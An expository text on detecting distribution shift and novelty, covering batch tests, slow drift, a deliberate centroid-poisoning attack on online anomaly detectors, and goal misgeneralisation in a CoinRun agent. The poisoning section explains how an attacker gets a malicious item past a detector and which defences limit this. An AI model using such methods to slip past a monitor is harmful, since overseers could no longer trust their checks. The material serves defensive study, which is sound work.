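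In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how well batch tests work on images. They altered test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compared samples of 10 to 10,000 images from the altered sets with unaltered images. Because images have hundreds or thousands of pixel values, they first reduced each image to a few numbers, trying several methods.

The best method overall used the ten class probabilities from a classifier trained on the ordinary data. It ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability and reported a shift if any of the ten tests was significant at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Class probabilities are a poor novelty score for a single item, but their distribution over a batch changes when the mix of items changes.

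The table shows how often this method detected some of the shifts. Each figure is an average over both datasets and over shifts that affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Images removed from one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
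| Moderate image changes and removal together | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Removing images from one class changes the class mix, and the test often missed this. But each class makes up only about a tenth of the data, so removing even a whole class changes the mix much less than a shift from 60/40 to 5/95 does.

The share of images affected also mattered. With 100 images, the method detected 64% of shifts that affected all of them but only 25% of those that affected a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when a shift affects few of the images, which agrees with the calculation for the rare class at 5.

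With enough data, a batch test also detects differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which most users treat as samples from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, and the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right, but the classifier still performed well on these images.

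One way to find out whether a shift is harmful is to train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. A person then labels the images it most confidently identifies as new, to measure the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

These experiments used separate batches of independent images. Rabanser and colleagues left data streams for future work because neighbouring items in a stream are often strongly correlated, and a test that ignores this can give misleading results.

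### Why swapped labels need labelled data

No test on inputs alone can detect swapped labels, because the swap doesn't change the input distribution, *p*(*x*). Any score computed from the inputs, whether a distance, a density or an embedding, has the same distribution before and after the swap, so more data doesn't help.

Labelling only the most unusual items wouldn't help either, since none of them look different from before. Someone has to label a random sample. After a complete swap, the first one or two labels would reveal the problem, but a partial change takes more labels to detect. If items above 11 now count as A, the change affects 6.3% of all items, and a random sample needs 46 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected item.

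### How updating hides slow drift

Detectors for data streams often update their clusters so that harmless changes don't cause repeated false alarms. These updates can also hide changes the operator would want to know about.

Suppose a detector moves a centroid a fraction η of the way towards each new item, while the true mean of the cluster moves by *v* per item. If the centroid is a distance *L* behind the mean, each new item adds *v* to the lag, and each update removes η*L* on average. The lag therefore settles near

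*L* = *v*/η

With η = 0.05 and *v* = 0.01, the lag is 0.2 standard deviations. At a threshold of 3, the detector flags about 0.36% of the cluster's items, compared with 0.31% when there is no drift. (The second figure is above 0.27% because a centroid that follows every item also moves randomly.) The increase from drift is too small to notice, but after 1,000 items from cluster A, its mean has moved from 0 to 10, the original centre of B. With the centroid fixed at 0, the detector would be flagging half of A's new items by the time the mean reached 3, after 300 items.

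Many detectors update a centroid only with items they accept, which limits how fast it can follow a drifting cluster. In this example, the centroid could not keep up with drift faster than about 0.07 per item. The detector would then reject more and more items, slowing the updates further, and would soon flag almost everything. It therefore flags fast drift but misses slow drift over the same distance.

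A simple safeguard is to keep a copy of the original centroid and compare the updated one with it from time to time. After 100 items, the updated centroid in the example is at about 0.8. That is nearly four times the combined random error of the two centroids, so the drift is already visible. The comparison doesn't show whether the instrument or the thing it measures has changed.

### Poisoning a centroid deliberately

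An attacker can exploit the same updates. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a detector with one centroid that accepts anything within a radius *r* and learns from what it accepts. The attacker wants it to accept a particular malicious item outside that radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the current centroid and can send new data but can't alter stored data.

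An attacker's best strategy is to send items that lie exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious item. The detector accepts each item and moves its centroid slightly towards that item, which moves the edge too. The attacker repeats this until the malicious item falls inside the region.

The number of items needed depends on how much the detector remembers. Let *n* be the number of training items and *D* the distance that the centroid has to move, measured in radii. If the detector remembers everything, each new item has less influence than the last, and the attacker needs at least

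*n* (e^*D* − 1)

items, which grows exponentially with *D*. If the detector gives each new item a fixed weight of 1/*n*, as it would with a window of the last *n* items, the attacker needs only *nD*. The table applies both formulas to cluster A, with *n* = 60 and *r* = 3.

| Malicious item | *D* | Items needed if the detector remembers everything | Items needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
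| −5 | 0.67 | 57 | 40 |
| −15 | 4 | 3,216 | 240 |
| −33 | 10 | 1.3 million | 600 |

A detector that remembers every item is well protected against distant targets, but it adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes. With the fixed weight, the update is the same as in the drift example, with η = 1/*n*. An η of 0.05 corresponds to a window of 20 items, so 14 malicious ones would be enough to reach −5.

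Kloft and Laskov also tried a window that discards the stored item nearest to each new one, which should keep the stored data more varied. The number of items an attacker needed still grew only linearly. They tested this version on real web requests, with 250 in the window and 20 kinds of attack, and the attacker never had to send more than about 90.

**Limiting the attacker's share.** These figures assume that no ordinary items arrive during the attack. In practice, ordinary items keep pulling the centroid back. If a fraction ν of the items come from the attacker, each of those pushes the centroid by *r*/*n*, while each ordinary item pulls it back by *Dr*/*n* on average. The two balance when

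*D* = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by only 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack continues. The attacker would need to control 40% of the traffic to make the detector accept an item at −5.

This calculation assumes that the detector learns from every genuine member of A. But by the time the centroid reaches −2, the detector rejects 16% of them, and these no longer pull the centroid back. An attacker could therefore succeed with a smaller share than calculated.

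The rejected items also reveal the attack. Kloft and Laskov propose that the detector return to an earlier state and stop updating when the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by at most 0.058 radii on average, close to the figure without rejections. To estimate the rate reliably, they suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours before learning from it.

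In their data, the real attacks were much closer to normal traffic than an item at −5 is to cluster A. By their formula, the attacker needed 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. When they simulated the hardest attack, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Such shares could be hard to reach on a busy website but easy on a quiet one.

The limits also assume that ordinary traffic doesn't drift. Drift alone can trigger the false-alarm defence, which stops the detector from updating when it needs to adapt.

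### When the embedding omits what changed

A neural network can map very different inputs to the same embedding. Suppose every item in the small example also has a temperature, which was always 20 °C during training. Because temperature never varied, it didn't help the network distinguish A from B, so the embedding may not depend on it. If it doesn't, an item at 0 with a temperature of 90 °C gets the same embedding as an ordinary item at 0 with a temperature of 20 °C. No detector or batch test that uses only the embeddings can then tell the two items apart. A detector that used the raw inputs would easily catch the hot item.

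Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any method that reduces inputs to fewer numbers has this problem, but they speculate that such cases are extremely rare unless someone creates them on purpose. A video game experiment suggests that ordinary training can also produce them.

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a test in which the coin is somewhere else. The agent still avoids monsters and jumps over gaps, but it ignores the coin and runs to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Reaching the coin and reaching the wall led to the same behaviour in training, so the training data didn't show which goal was correct.

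In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agent's internal features represent the coin. They trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. One controller received the screen as input, and the other received only the agent's internal features.

| Controller's input | Requests for help when the coin was visible | Requests when it wasn't |
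|---|---|---|
| Screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The first controller learned to react to the coin, while the second reacted to ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't capture the coin, because the agent could earn its reward without detecting it. This evidence is indirect, since a controller might fail to use information that the features contain. Training a small model to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct check.

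More varied training data can prevent this failure, but someone has to think of the variation beforehand. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

### Detectors against goal misgeneralisation

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether standard novelty scores could be used to decide when the agent should ask for help. They trained one agent on the normal game and an expert on the version with moved coins. Whenever a score crossed its threshold, the expert chose the agent's next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels at a range of thresholds so they could compare methods at the same rate of asking for help.

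Five scores measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action, for example by the probability of its most likely action. The sixth method was Deep SVDD, which trains a network to pack ordinary data into as small a sphere as possible and uses the distance from the centre as the novelty score. It is therefore a nearest-centroid rule with a single cluster and learned features. Deep SVDD had two versions, one using the screen and the other using the agent's features.

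Agents collected more coins with every method of asking for help than they did alone, but this was also true when they asked at random. Random requests clearly beat the five uncertainty scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Agents that used the uncertainty scores mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Agents that used the feature-based version of Deep SVDD asked at points spread over the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

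The uncertainty scores changed little under the shift. A threshold that made the agent ask for help on 20% of steps in training also made it ask on about 20% of steps in the test, so a batch test on these scores would have had little to detect.

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a 2026 follow-up led by Pavel Czempin. In this version, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks. The comparison included the following methods:

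- **MaxProb** and **MaxLogit** ask when the agent's preferred action has a low probability, or a low score before conversion to a probability.
- **Ensemble** is a more elaborate out-of-distribution detection method.
- **Deep SVDD** again had a version for the screen and one for the agent's features.
- **Heuristic** asks with the same fixed probability on every step, whatever is happening.
- **Random** decides at the start of each level whether to ask.

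MaxProb and Heuristic did best, while Ensemble and Deep SVDD failed to beat Random. Plaut suggests that a small object in a new place is a subtler shift than those in the usual benchmarks.

Heuristic works because levels that go wrong last longer. An agent that asks with 1% probability on each step has a 39% chance of asking within 50 steps and a 99% chance within 500, so an agent stuck at the wall will almost certainly get help eventually. Plaut points out that this relies on the wrong goal being harmless, since the expert can still go back for the coin. If touching the wall killed the agent, help would come too late. The same reasoning may explain why MaxProb did well here but not in the earlier study, where an agent that asked at the wall got help for only one step at a time.

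These results don't rule out every cluster-based method, because neither study lists a Mahalanobis distance or a Dirichlet process mixture among its methods. But if the agent's features omit the coin, no score computed from those features could depend on it.

A broader benchmark, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods for deciding when an expert should take control, across 19 environments that included grid puzzles, video games and simulated robots. The methods had no access to the expert or the test conditions during training. Again, none was consistently best, and all performed far worse than a near-optimal policy trained on the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the simple kind of policy the methods used, not to how they chose among candidate policies.

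### Asking for help after a flag

Plaut argues that when a detector flags a situation as unfamiliar, the system should ask for help or fall back on a safe action. He gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only worked on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Its training is compatible with the vase being precious, worthless or something to get rid of, so even after detecting the vase, the robot needs someone to tell it what to do.

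Learning by trial and error isn't safe when a single mistake can be permanent. Suppose one of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to none, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent can find out only by trying one, and it can't go back if it picks the wrong one.

Plaut and colleagues proved that a mentor can solve this problem. Their agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks the mentor for an action when its situation is too far from anything it has experienced. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

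The proof requires that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut illustrates the first requirement with spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the two would be close in size but not in risk. CoinRun fails the second requirement if the agent measures similarity with its own features, because moving the coin may not change the measured distance at all.

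For cases where no mentor is available, Sarah Liaw and Plaut analysed an agent that can decline to act, for a reward of zero. It acts in situations close to its training data, cautiously explores slightly less familiar ones, and declines in very unfamiliar ones. Its average reward approaches the best possible if rewards change gradually with distance from the training data and if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, a condition that drifting data would violate.

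Plaut and colleagues tried a simpler approach with language models that use software tools. They added an instruction to quit whenever the model couldn't rule out harmful consequences, and tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks. On a scale of 0 to 3, scored by another language model, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. Each model judged the risk itself, without a novelty detector. Plaut notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of being able to quit from the effect of being told to be careful.
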